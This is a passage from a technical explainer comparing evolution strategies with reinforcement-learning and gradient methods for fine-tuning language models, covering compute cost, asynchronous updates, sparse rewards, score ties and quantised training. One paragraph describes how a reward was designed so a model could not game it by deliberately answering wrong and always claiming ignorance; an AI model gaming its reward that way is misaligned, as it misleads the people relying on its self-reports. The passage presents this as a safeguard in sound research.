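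For most of their language experiments, Sarkar and colleagues chose RWKV-7, a recurrent model that stores earlier text in a fixed amount of memory, leaving more for candidates. On Countdown, one GPU generated 1,024 answers at a time under EGGROLL but only 64 under GRPO. In the same time, EGGROLL made 618 updates and GRPO made 915. EGGROLL finished with higher accuracy, but if each update used one full batch, it generated about 633,000 answers to GRPO's 59,000, nearly eleven times as many.

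### Faster is not the same as cheaper

Adding machines shortens training time but doesn't reduce the total computation. In Salimans and colleagues' humanoid task, the 18-core run used about 200 core-hours and the 1,440-core run used about 240. Their one-hour Atari runs used about as much computation as one-day runs of the reinforcement learning method they compared against.

Whether ES takes less computation than reinforcement learning depends on how many more answers it needs. Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*, count about two operations per weight for each token in a forward pass and four in a backward pass. GRPO needs three forward passes per token (to generate it, to get the reference model's probability and to train) and one backward pass, or about ten operations per weight. ES needs only the forward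 pass that generates the token, or about two operations per weight. By this count, ES can generate five times as many answers with the same computation.

In practice the allowance is smaller, because generation produces one token at a time and uses GPUs less efficiently than training does. In the ESSA measurements, generation took 52% of the LoRA-GRPO step. Removing the rest of the step would have left time for less than twice as many answers, unless the GPUs also ran fuller batches.

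The number of answers ESSA generated varied widely. In runs of equal length on eight GPUs, it generated 201,600 answers to LoRA-GRPO's 204,800 in one comparison on GSM8K, but 489,600 to 184,320 in another. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it generated 1.76 million to LoRA-GRPO's 123,000, or 14 times as many. Each answer also needs a score, which takes little compute when a short program does the checking but may take a great deal otherwise.

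Using more computation on each step does not always help. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a suitable product. Their smallest ES run used 0.40 times as much computation as GRPO and completed 72.7% of 128 held-out tasks. Their largest used 2.81 times as much as GRPO and completed 74.2%, only two more tasks. GRPO completed 77.3%. In pretraining, where ES needs huge populations, Sarkar and colleagues' largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training a comparable network with backpropagation.

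GPU-hours are a better guide to energy use than elapsed time. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so on 128 GPUs ESSA would have used up to 29 kilowatt-hours to reach its target and LoRA-GRPO up to 229. On 16 GPUs, the figures are 38 and 74. All four figures overstate the real use, especially for LoRA-GRPO on 128 GPUs, because underused processors draw less power. A user who cared more about energy than speed would run LoRA-GRPO on 16 GPUs rather than 128, because it used a third as many GPU-hours there.

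People with few GPUs gain the least from parallelism. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard ES often needs substantial GPU-hours, which means long waits when there are few GPUs to split the work across.

### Updating without waiting

In an ordinary ES step, every machine waits for the slowest candidate. Salimans and colleagues limited the idle time by stopping any game that reached twice the average length, which kept their processors busy at least half the time. The problem is worse for language models that act as agents, because one attempt may finish in two turns and another in fifteen.

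Hoy and colleagues removed the wait by having each GPU start a new candidate as soon as it returns the result of the last one. Each result contains the seed, the score and the version number of the weights the GPU started from. A coordinating program updates the weights as soon as it has N results, discarding any that are too old. It adds each remaining result's noise, weighted by its score, to the current weights without correcting for the result's age.

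On WebShop, with 16 candidates per update, this asynchronous version finished at 71.9%, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary one, a difference of one task in 128. About 19% of the results it used were one update old. Hoy and colleagues then delayed results on purpose:

| Results used in each update | Final success |
|---|---|
| All current | 72.7% |
| All 4 updates old | 71.1% |
| All 8 updates old | 76.6% |
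| Half current, the rest up to 128 updates old | 66.4% |
| All old, with the delay rising to 128 updates | 68.8% |

With one run per setting and only 128 tasks, differences of a few points mean little. Still, a delay of eight updates did no visible harm, but very long delays seem to have hurt results somewhat.

The size of the steps may explain this. With Hoy and colleagues' settings, one update moves a typical weight by about 0.0002, while the noise on each candidate is 0.0015. Since most of that movement is random, eight updates add up to only about 0.0005, and the model is still well within the region the old candidates sampled. After 128 updates the total is about 0.002, which exceeds the noise, so the old scores come from a region the model has largely left.

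GRPO also tolerated some delay. Its asynchronous version, which corrects for the age of its data, reached 82.8% accuracy, and it still reached 82.0% when nearly all its data was four updates old. At eight updates, it fell to 71.9%. ES may therefore tolerate long delays better, but GRPO did better with the short delays that arise naturally. The experiments measured only the effect on accuracy. Hoy and colleagues leave the question of how much time asynchronous ES saves in practice to future work.

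### Training over the internet

The tiny messages help most where network links are slow. Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) tested this in *SeedFlood* with a method close to MeZO. Each participant measures the loss at two opposite perturbations and sends its neighbours a seed and one number. Participants forward each new message once, until everyone has it, and then all make the same update.

With 16 participants in a ring, SeedFlood sent 400 KB over the entire training run. Exchanging full gradients for OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, took 526 GB per link, which would take half a day to send at 100 megabits per second. SeedFlood performed 4% worse than full gradient exchange on that model and 1.1% worse on the newer Qwen3-1.7B. The most heavily compressed gradient method needed 9.4 MB but scored 2 to 3 points below SeedFlood.

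With 16 participants, SeedFlood took 3 to 5 times as many iterations as gradient training with LoRA to reach the same loss. The gap narrowed as the network grew to 128 participants, because more perturbations per step made SeedFlood's estimate less noisy, while it became hard to keep all the copies of the model in agreement under the gradient methods. Participants in the gradient methods averaged only with their neighbours, so these results don't show how SeedFlood compares with gradient training in a data centre.

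In a larger network, each participant also has more noise to rebuild. Kim and colleagues reduce this work in a similar way to EGGROLL, by taking every perturbation from a shared set of rank-1 directions. Each participant first adds up the scores for each direction, then builds the combined update in one matrix multiplication. With thousands of messages, this was up to 2,000 times faster than rebuilding each perturbation separately. All their main experiments used labelled examples, so they do not show how well the method would train on rewards.

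Gradient training over the internet is improving too. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* reports matching or exceeding uncompressed training over slow links, including when training for reasoning. Its system can also split one model across several machines, which then exchange intermediate results. Exchanging seeds does not reduce that traffic. In the ES methods described here, each participant holds the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-weight model needs 64 GB of memory, far more than most home graphics cards have.

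## Learning from sparse, delayed and external rewards

An ES update uses one score per candidate, however long the candidate's answers are and however late the score arrives. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of individual tokens, so it has to divide the score for an answer among them. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it gets harder as answers get longer. ES avoids this problem, but sparse rewards can still hurt it by giving different candidates the same score.

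### One score for a thousand tokens

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token solution to a maths problem, makes an arithmetic slip at token 600 and gets a reward of 0. GRPO compares that reward with the rewards for other answers to the same problem. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains, GRPO typically applies the resulting number unchanged to every token, which makes the 599 good tokens less likely along with the bad one. Good steps appear more often in correct solutions, so these errors in credit average out, but only over many answers.

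PPO's value network estimates the expected reward partway through an answer, so a sudden drop in the estimate can reveal a mistake. According to *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), PPO's success with sparse rewards depends on how accurate those estimates are.

The problem is worst for agents that work over many turns. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes how a single final reward becomes a sparser and noisier signal for each step as tasks lengthen. Much of the research it covers tries to produce a signal for each step without paying people to label the steps. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the language model itself judges which actions contributed to a success after the fact. *Self-Credit* (2026) has the model cite the most important turns when it summarises its work, then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts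 at the same task. It reports better results than the strongest reinforcement learning baselines on search and research tasks. ES therefore has to compete with methods that are getting better at assigning credit to individual steps. However, Qiu and colleagues cite several papers suggesting that assigning credit to individual tokens may not help.

ES still has to divide credit for a score, among weights instead of tokens. When a copy with billions of altered weights does well, its score doesn't show which alterations helped. ES also ignores any information that arrives during the task. Tang, Choromanski and Kucukelbir (2019), in *Variance Reduction for Evolutionary Strategies via Structured Control Variates*, made ES estimates more accurate by using the step-by-step structure of a task, which suggests that plain ES discards useful information when that structure is available.

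### Does a longer answer mean more noise?

Salimans and colleagues made the main theoretical argument for ES on long tasks. If an episode has T actions and earns a total reward R, the two methods estimate the gradient from that episode as

policy gradient: R × [∇log p(a₁) + ∇log p(a₂) + … + ∇log p(a_T)]

ES: R × ε/σ

where p(a_t) is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step t. If the reward has little correlation with any single action, the variance of each estimate is roughly the variance of R multiplied by the variance of the other factor. For the policy gradient, that factor is a sum of T uncorrelated terms, so its variance grows in proportion to T. For ES, it does not involve T at all. If a new tokeniser split the same text into twice as many tokens, the policy gradient would become noisier and the ES estimate would not.

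The argument assumes that both methods explore to a similar extent and that no good value estimates are available. Discounting, which gives an action less credit for rewards that come long after it, also lowers the effective value of T. It works well in games where actions have short-lived effects, but is less suited to proofs, where an early mistake can invalidate everything after it.

In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the first half of the argument on a language model. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer one maths question 128 times, calculated the gradient from each answer and measured its squared distance from the average gradient. In the attention matrices of the last layer, this distance grew in proportion to the answer's length. *Think, then Score* (2026), which studies models that judge videos, also reports that gradient variance rises with length and gives a theoretical analysis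 of why.

GRPO reduces this noise by dividing each answer's contribution by its length, but this shrinks the useful part of the update too. With G answers of equal length L, He and colleagues' formulas give:

expected update ∝ 1/L

typical noise ∝ 1/√(GL)

noise relative to the update ∝ √(L/G)

Making answers four times as long therefore doubles the relative noise, and it takes four times as many answers to cancel this out. He and colleagues propose a different weighting that stops the update from shrinking. With this weighting, DAPO, a relative of GRPO, took 375 steps to reach an accuracy that it otherwise took 1,000 steps to reach. The new weighting at best matches GRPO's relative noise, so longer answers are still noisier.

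This part of the argument does seem to carry over to language models, but it concerns how fast the noise grows with answer length, not how much there is. The variance of ε/σ is d/σ² for a model with d weights, or 7 × 10¹⁵ for 7 billion weights and a σ of 0.001. Even if the squared length of the gradient for a typical token were as large as 10,000, answers would have to be about 700 billion tokens long for the policy gradient to be as noisy as ES. Lower total variance therefore cannot be the reason ES works on language models. However, comparing totals overstates ES's disadvantage, since most of its noise lies in directions that hardly affect behaviour.

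Longer answers may also hurt ES. When one token changes in a longer answer, more of the following text can change with it, so more of the difference between two copies of the model may be luck. On WebShop, where attempts took up to about fifteen turns, Hoy and colleagues' ES runs finished slightly behind GRPO. This is only one task, but according to the episode-length argument, ES should have an advantage on tasks like it.

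### Reinforcement learning accepts black-box rewards too

A non-differentiable reward is not, by itself, a reason to choose ES, because the policy-gradient formula above multiplies by R without differentiating it. Advocates still often recommend ES for such rewards. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, give outcome-only rewards for language models as a case where gradients are unavailable or noisy.

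ES needs neither token probabilities nor backpropagation, so it can train a model that always picks its top choice, or a system with trainable parts that backpropagation cannot pass through. An ordinary language model already provides token probabilities and allows backpropagation, so for most developers this flexibility is convenient but not essential.

Sarkar and colleagues tried an external reward from finance. They first trained a model with 360 million weights to predict the stream of orders for Google shares, then used EGGROLL to train it to sell 30 shares within ten steps of a simulated market. They measured profit relative to the starting price, and that profit depended on every trade the model made. Each candidate's reward was the rank of its profit. After 6,500 rounds of training, the average profit was about 155% higher.

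The simulator made this possible by letting Sarkar and colleagues run 65,536 attempts in parallel. If each round used all of them once, training took about 426 million attempts. They trained on one fixed period in January 2023, so the gain may not carry over to other market conditions. Reinforcement learning researchers had already worked on the same problem, although usually with a simplified set of actions. The experiment shows that ES can learn from profit, but it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could too.

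### Scoring several answers together

A stronger case for ES comes from objectives that depend on more than one answer. One example is pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k tries is right. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, however many tries it gets. A model that picks between them at random is right only 50% of the time with one try but 94% with four, because it will usually have given both answers by then. Training for several tries therefore rewards variety that training for one try discourages.

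Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, with 256 perturbations per step. They trained for either the score on a single try or pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four tries is correct. Each score improved when it was the training objective. The number of different final answers among four tries rose during training on pass@4 and fell during training on a single try.

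They argue that reinforcement learning cannot easily optimise pass@k, because the score depends on several samples and is not differentiable. They did not run reinforcement learning on it for comparison, and the argument seems too strong. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent try, then

expected pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the slope of this with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. Reinforcement learning could estimate p from its samples and multiply its usual gradient for each question by that factor. With k = 4, the factor is 2.9 when p is 0.1 and 0.004 when p is 0.9, so training would concentrate on questions the model usually gets wrong. With ES, the developer can skip the algebra and simply change the scoring program.

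In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used ES to train models to recognise whether they know a fact. Each perturbed copy answers a trivia question in one conversation and reports whether it knows the answer in another, where it cannot see what it wrote.

The reward for saying "no" is 1 point, whether or not the copy's answer to the trivia question is right. Saying "yes" earns 2 points if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so "yes" has the higher expected reward only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Park and colleagues chose these values to prevent a form of cheating. If they had rewarded only agreement between the two replies, a copy could have earned full marks by deliberately answering every question wrong and always claiming ignorance.

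They measured the result with a statistic called d′, which compares how often a model says "yes" when its answer is right and when it is wrong:

d′ = z(share of right answers with a "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with a "yes")

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model whose "yes" carries no information scores 0, even if it says "yes" to everything and is nearly always right. For Qwen2.5-3B, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The published error rates imply that the untrained model said "yes" for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, and that the trained model did so for 71% and 31%. Four other open models improved to between 0.89 and 0.94. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95, although they had not been trained on this task as the open models had.

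Park and colleagues chose ES partly because backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across two separate conversations. Reinforcement learning does not need that gradient because it could use the joint reward to raise or lower the probabilities of both replies. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) builds on GRPO for a related purpose, training models to estimate their own uncertainty.

ES should have a larger advantage when an objective cannot be scored one question at a time. Suppose a developer wanted to maximise the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy over 1,000 questions. A policy-gradient method could treat all 1,000 answers as one episode, but the noise would grow with their combined length. ES would calculate one correlation for each copy of the model and use it as that copy's score. Neither pass@k nor the trivia experiment tests this, because both average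 scores calculated separately for each question.

### When the copies tie

The claim in Salimans and colleagues' 2017 announcement that ES "does not suffer in settings with sparse rewards" is true when rewards come late, but not when they are often equal. If a verifier marks each copy's 16 answers right or wrong, a copy's score can take only 17 values, and two copies may well get the same one.

Sung Cho and Gyubin Han calculated how often this happens in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Like MeZO, their method compares two opposite perturbations, so a pair with equal scores gives no direction. The probability of a tie is approximately

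q ≈ 1 / √(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

where B is the batch size (the number of questions each copy answers), p is the model's accuracy before training, and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' correctness on the same question. If ρ is close to 1, the copies get nearly the same questions right.

The formula comes from comparing the two copies question by question. Each question contributes +1 if only the first copy is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. These contributions average zero and each has variance 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), so their sum over the batch has variance 2Bp(1 − p)(1 − ρ). For a reasonably large batch, the sum roughly follows a bell curve. The copies tie when the sum is zero, and the probability of this is roughly the height of the curve at zero, 1/√(2π × variance).

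For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, with B = 16, p = 0.466 and ρ = 0.424, the steps are:

p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) = 0.466 × 0.534 × 0.576 = 0.143

4π × 16 × 0.143 ≈ 28.8

q ≈ 1/√28.8 ≈ 0.19

Cho and Han tested 200 pairs, and 19% tied. With one pair per step, nearly a fifth of the steps would teach the model nothing. With two pairs, both tie 0.19² ≈ 4% of the time. Cho and Han want at least one useful pair in 95% of steps, so they need at least two pairs, or four copies, per step.

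They repeated the test for other batch sizes and models, always on GSM8K and before any training:

| Model size | Accuracy | Ties, B = 4 | Ties, B = 16 | Ties, B = 32 | Pairs needed, B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31% | 34.5% | 16.5% | 14.0% | 3 |
| 1.5 billion | 47% | 40.0% | 19.0% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 7 billion | 64% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 5 |

At B = 16 or 32, every model needs only two pairs. The largest model ties most often in small batches because its copies agree more (ρ is about 0.6). Halving q takes four times as many questions, because q falls with the square root of B. At 200 questions per copy, the number Qiu and colleagues used for Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight model would tie only about 5% of the time on GSM8K.

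Ties become a serious problem when a model almost never succeeds. Suppose accuracy is 1%, with B = 16 and ρ = 0.424 as before. The bell-curve approximation is poor here, but counting outcomes directly gives a tie about 84% of the time, so ES would need 18 pairs. Increasing the population doesn't help if no copy ever solves a problem.

GRPO has a similar weakness. *A Brief Overview* (2026) notes that a group of answers gives no training signal if they are all correct or all wrong. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of eight answers will be entirely wrong 66% of the time. Neither method has a clear advantage on such questions, since both need enough successes to compare with the failures. A reward that gives partial credit would help both.

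A smooth reward would remove almost all ties. With the log-probability the model gives to a known correct answer, which most of the MeZO experiments use as the score, two copies almost never tie, and one pair per step is enough. But this score requires the correct text and access to the model's probabilities, so using it gives up part of the appeal of ES.

### Why z-scores made two pairs fail

Cho and Han found that training with two pairs of copies failed under the usual z-scoring, even though four copies should be enough by this calculation. They trained the three models on GSM8K and on TREC, a question-sorting task, for 200 steps with B = 16. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. With raw scores, accuracy improved in five and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K.

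The problem comes from z-scoring only two numbers. Ties cannot explain it, since both pairs rarely tie at once. Let A₁ and A₂ be the score differences for the two pairs, with A₁ the larger. Subtracting their mean leaves (A₁ − A₂)/2 and −(A₁ − A₂)/2. Their standard deviation is also (A₁ − A₂)/2, so dividing by it always gives +1 and −1, however large or small the gap between A₁ and A₂ is.

Suppose the first pair differs by one question out of 16 and the second pair ties. The raw scores are 0.0625 and 0, so the model takes a small step along the first perturbation and none along the second. The z-scores are +1 and −1, so the model takes a full-size step, half of it backwards along the second perturbation, which made no measured difference. A lead of eight questions in the first pair would have produced the same step. With z-scores, steps don't shrink when the evidence is weak, as they do with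 raw scores, so the model moves just as far on a difference that may be luck.

The experiment does not fully separate this effect from the effect of step length, because Cho and Han used the same learning rate in both versions. For the 1.5-billion-weight model on GSM8K, z-scoring would have made the first steps roughly five to seven times as long, depending on how the program calculated the standard deviation. A lower learning rate might also have prevented the collapse, though the length of the steps still would not have depended on the strength of the evidence.

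Larger populations are less affected. Z-scoring four differences of 0, 0, 1 and 2 questions preserves their proportions, but gives the same result as for 0, 0, 4 and 8. Cho and Han suggest setting a minimum standard deviation to prevent tiny differences from producing large steps, but they did not test it. Sarkar and colleagues' scoring may already provide some protection, because it divides by the spread of scores on individual questions, which stays large even when the copies' averages are nearly equal.

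Cho and Han do not claim that two pairs are always enough. A pair with unequal scores gives ES a direction for its update, but that direction may be poor. Their result means that when a small population fails, it is worth checking the scoring formula before adding more copies.

### What each score costs

ES often needs more scores than reinforcement learning because it learns less from each one. When Korotyshova and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval with ESSA, they tested 24 candidates per step on 500 prompts each. Each step's 12,000 scores were then averaged into 24 numbers, one per candidate. A gradient method uses each answer's score together with a slope for every trainable weight.

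Over four hours on eight GPUs, ESSA used 1,764,000 reward queries, LoRA-GRPO used 122,880 and PPO used 51,200. PPO ended at almost the same accuracy as ESSA, which used about 34 times as many queries. The extra queries added little overhead in practice because a short program checks the answers.

A slower judge would change the comparison. By Hoy and colleagues' count, ES needs about two operations per weight for each token and GRPO about ten. If scoring adds s operations to both, ES uses less computation only when it needs fewer than

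(10 + s) / (2 + s)

times as many answers. With a free verifier, that limit is 5. A reward model as large as the model in training, reading each answer once, makes s about 2 and lowers the limit to 3. With a reward model ten times larger, the limit is about 1.4. Real limits also depend on how well each method keeps its GPUs busy, but a more expensive judge always favours the method that needs fewer answers.

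This may have happened in ESSA's run on HelpSteer2, a set of prompts for training general assistants. Korotyshova and colleagues again trained Llama-3.1-8B for four hours on eight GPUs, but with a learned reward model scoring the answers. ESSA made 144,000 queries, a twelfth of its IFEval total, while LoRA-GRPO made 163,840 and reached a higher reward. Longer answers and smaller batches may also have slowed ESSA down. Korotyshova and colleagues warn that a reward model that needs a lot of compute could reduce or eliminate ESSA's speed advantage.

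Using human raters would almost certainly eliminate any speed advantage ESSA has. At 30 seconds per answer, people would need 14,700 hours to rate the IFEval answers for ESSA, compared with 1,024 hours for LoRA-GRPO and 427 hours for PPO. A developer who wants ES to learn from human judgement therefore has to train a reward model first.

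## Quantised models and low-power hardware

Developers often store each of a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller GPU or a phone. ES only needs to run the model, so a device that can run a compressed model might also be able to train it. However, rounding can erase the small changes that ES makes to the weights, and a slow device may need weeks for the forward passes.

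### Rounding weights to integers

Quantisation divides each weight by a scale and rounds the result to the nearest integer. Suppose four weights share one scale, and the stored integers run from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. If the largest weight is 0.070, the scale is 0.070/7 = 0.010.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.070 |
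| −0.033 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.030 |
| 0.012 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, more weights share a scale. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) used groups of 64 weights, each with a scale and an offset. If those two numbers take 16 bits each, the total is 4.5 bits per weight, and a 7-billion-weight model shrinks from 14 GB to about 4 GB. The INT4 and INT8 formats store weights as 4-bit and 8-bit integers. W8A8 also stores the activations in 8 bits, so the chip can multiply integers directly.

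Rounding has no useful derivative. If weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.01, raising a weight from 0.012 to 0.013 leaves its stored integer at 1, so the slope is zero. At 0.015 the integer jumps to 2. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

One workaround, the straight-through estimator, keeps a high-precision copy of the weights. The forward pass uses the rounded values, and the backward pass treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1. If a weight starts at 0.010 and each update raises its high-precision copy by 0.001, the model keeps using 0.010 until the copy passes 0.015, then switches to 0.020. The copy uses extra memory, and the method applies a gradient computed at the rounded weights to the unrounded ones.

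QLoRA, a widely used method from 2023, freezes the 4-bit weights and trains 16-bit LoRA corrections beside them. The gradient passes through the frozen weights as it would through any multiplication by a constant. QLoRA therefore trains quantised models with backpropagation, although it never changes the stored integers. Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026) go too far in *Quantized Evolution Strategies* when they state that methods based on backpropagation cannot train quantised models.

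The limitation matters when the finished model must consist only of 4-bit weights. Wu, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with QLoRA and reached 38.2% on GSM8K, a school maths test. When they added QLoRA's corrections to the main weights and rounded again, accuracy fell to 24.8%, slightly below the 25.9% the 4-bit model scored before fine-tuning. On MASSIVE, where the model turns a user's request into a structured command, exact matches fell from 63.4% to zero. Most of the corrections were probably smaller than half a rounding step, so rounding removed them.

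But few developers need to merge the corrections. Wu and colleagues calculate that keeping them separate raises average storage from 4 to 4.08 bits per weight. For a phone maker with many users, one shared model plus a small correction for each user takes far less space than a separate 4-bit model for each.

### When the noise rounds to zero

ES runs into the same problem when it changes the stored integers directly. With the scale in the table, a weight must move by at least 0.005 to reach the next integer. Qiu and colleagues used a noise scale of 0.001, so a change that large is five standard deviations from the mean. If every group had this scale, a perturbation of 7 billion weights would change only about 4,000 of them. Qiu and colleagues' typical update, 0.00009 per weight, would change none.

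Stochastic rounding moves a weight by a whole step at random, with a probability chosen so that the average change equals the intended one. With a step of 0.01 and a noise scale of 0.001, it would move about 8% of the weights, which is enough to make a copy that behaves differently. Updates are harder to apply accurately. If each update should add 0.0001 to a weight, the weight has a 1% chance of jumping by 0.01 each time. After 100 updates, the expected total is 0.01, as intended, but the standard deviation is also about 0.01.

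In *QuZO* (2025), Zhou, Yang and colleagues use random rounding of this kind to train with 4-bit or 8-bit forward passes. They report results comparable to MeZO's, and 2.94 times less memory use than quantised gradient methods when fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B. According to Xu and colleagues, QuZO's estimate of the gradient is correct on average, but the errors from rounding each update build up like a random walk and can drown out the signal.

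*Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* introduces a different method, QZO, which keeps the integers fixed and perturbs the scales. Scales are continuous, so small changes aren't lost to rounding. Raising the scale in the table from 0.010 to 0.011 changes the restored weights to 0.077, −0.033, 0.011 and 0. QZO saves enough memory to fine-tune Llama-2-13B on one 24 GB GPU. But all the weights in a group grow or shrink by the same factor, and a weight stored as zero stays at zero.

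### Carrying the remainder forward

Quantized Evolution Strategies (QES), Xu and colleagues' method, saves whatever part of an update rounding would discard and adds it to the next update. Let ĝ be the ES estimate of the gradient, α the learning rate and e the remainder carried over from earlier steps. Each update then has three parts:

u = αĝ + e

change in the weight = u, rounded to a whole number of steps

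new e = u − change in the weight

Suppose the rounding step is 0.010 and each update should add 0.002. After two updates the weight has not moved and the remainder is 0.004. The third update brings the remainder to 0.006, which rounds up to 0.010, so the weight moves by 0.010 and the remainder becomes −0.004. After five updates the remainder is zero and the weight has moved by the intended 0.010.

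Throughout training, the stored weight plus its remainder equals the value the weight would have had without rounding. The remainder never exceeds half a quantisation step, so the stored weight stays within half a step of that value.

A 16-bit remainder for each weight would take four times as much memory as the 4-bit model. Xu and colleagues instead store the random seeds and rewards from recent steps, which take a few kilobytes, and recalculate the remainders at every update. With a window of 50 steps, each update repeats the arithmetic of the last 50 steps. Shortening the window to 20 steps cuts this work by 60%, but lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 14.75% in their test.

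The short window weakens the half-step guarantee. Xu and colleagues shrink old remainders by 10% at each step so that they fade before they leave the window. A steady update can therefore build up to at most ten times its size, so an update smaller than a twentieth of a rounding step never changes the weight. This means QES still needs fairly large updates. In the QES experiments, about 1% of the weights changed at each step.

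On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, QES raised the accuracy of a 4-bit Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights from 3.5% to 16%, while QuZO reached 5.25%. With the 3-billion-weight version, QES raised accuracy from 14.25% to 31.85%, while QuZO reached 25.7%. Saving the remainders helped on this puzzle, especially with the smaller model.

### Using gradients to choose the integers

Wu and colleagues' method, GradCodeS, uses backpropagation to decide which integers to try changing, then tests the changes with forward passes. One step runs as follows:

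1. The program computes the gradient for the restored weights.
2. It converts this into a gradient for the stored integers, by multiplying each slope by the amount the weight would change if its integer moved by one.
3. It takes a gradient step, which usually ends at fractional values, and draws several sets of valid integers near that point.
4. It measures the loss for each set and keeps the best, or keeps the current integers if none is better.

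The conversion in step 2 can reverse the weights' order of importance. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, two weights have slopes of 1 and 0.6, and scales of 0.1 and 10. Lowering the first integer by one reduces the loss by 0.1, while lowering the second by one reduces it by 6. The ordinary gradient ranks the first weight higher, although changing the second integer reduces the loss 60 times as much.

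Steps 3 and 4 resemble a guided evolutionary search. In a comparison of ways to draw candidates, the program selected guided candidates 68% of the time and candidates drawn with plain Gaussian noise 6% of the time.

Wu and colleagues compared the main methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averaging three runs. PV-Tuning, an earlier gradient method, alternately adjusts the integers and the continuous values that go with them.

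| Method | Finished weights | GSM8K | MASSIVE, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4-bit | 25.9% | 0% |
| QES | 4-bit | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| QuZO | 4-bit | 26.5% | 46.4% |
| QZO | 4-bit | 27.6% | 45.2% |
| PV-Tuning | 4-bit | 36.9% | 64.5% |
| GradCodeS, low-rank version | 4-bit | 40.5% | 67.4% |
| LoRA with backpropagation | 16-bit | 38.9% | 63.1% |

The three forward-only methods improved the model considerably on MASSIVE, where its main problem before training was probably the output format, but by less than two points on GSM8K. QES did slightly worse than QuZO on both tasks, the reverse of Xu and colleagues' result.

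The test does not suit ES particularly well, because all the methods learned from example answers instead of rewards. Wu and colleagues also had an interest in showing their own method was better. Even so, a gain of half a point on GSM8K is poor for a method meant to make quantised models trainable. GradCodeS does much better, but it needs the backward pass that ES was meant to avoid.

### Searching beside the frozen weights

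ESSA avoids the rounding problem in the same way as QLoRA. It keeps the large weight matrices in 4 or 8 bits and searches over LoRA corrections stored at higher precision, so small changes are not rounded away.

Korotyshova and colleagues measured how quantisation affects accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B. They trained on PRM800K, a set of maths problems, with 64 candidates per generation and 256 problems per candidate, and tested on MATH500. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 84.5% with 16-bit weights, 84.1% with 8-bit weights and 83.4% with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit model solved about five or six fewer problems out of 500 than the 16-bit model, a small loss given that its weights need roughly a quarter of the memory.

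The 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 takes 144 GB at 16 bits per weight, more than one 80 GB GPU can hold. At 4 bits it takes about 36 GB, so Korotyshova and colleagues could test one candidate on each GPU, whereas their GRPO runs split the model across four. But much of this difference comes from quantisation rather than ES, since a gradient method could also keep its frozen weights in 4 bits, as QLoRA does. Korotyshova and colleagues did not report GRPO runs with 4-bit weights.

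Four-bit weights take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights, and the MeZO paper reports using one twelfth of the memory of backpropagation. Xu and colleagues multiply these savings to suggest that the same hardware could train models 10 to 100 times larger. But the twelvefold figure compares MeZO with full 16-bit training, and probably overstates even that difference. A developer who chose QES over QLoRA would save much less memory.

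### Training a network of integers from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train EGG, a language model that works entirely with integers. EGG is a small recurrent network with 8-bit weights and six layers, each 256 numbers wide. It clips any result outside the 8-bit range to the largest or smallest value allowed. This clipping is non-linear, so it lets the network compute more than a weighted sum without separate activation functions.

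EGG, an integer model, was trained to predict text one character at a time, with 16 sequences per step and populations of up to 1,048,576. Its best test score was 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation on 32-bit numbers, scored 3.58. EGG's largest run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer.

The transformer was also a weak baseline, because Sarkar and colleagues trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent, which usually works much worse on transformers than Adam does. Large language models typically score below 1 bit per byte, so both networks were poor at predicting text. The experiment still shows that ES can train a network built from operations with no useful derivative. However, EGG did much worse on the same data with a population of 2, as in MeZO.

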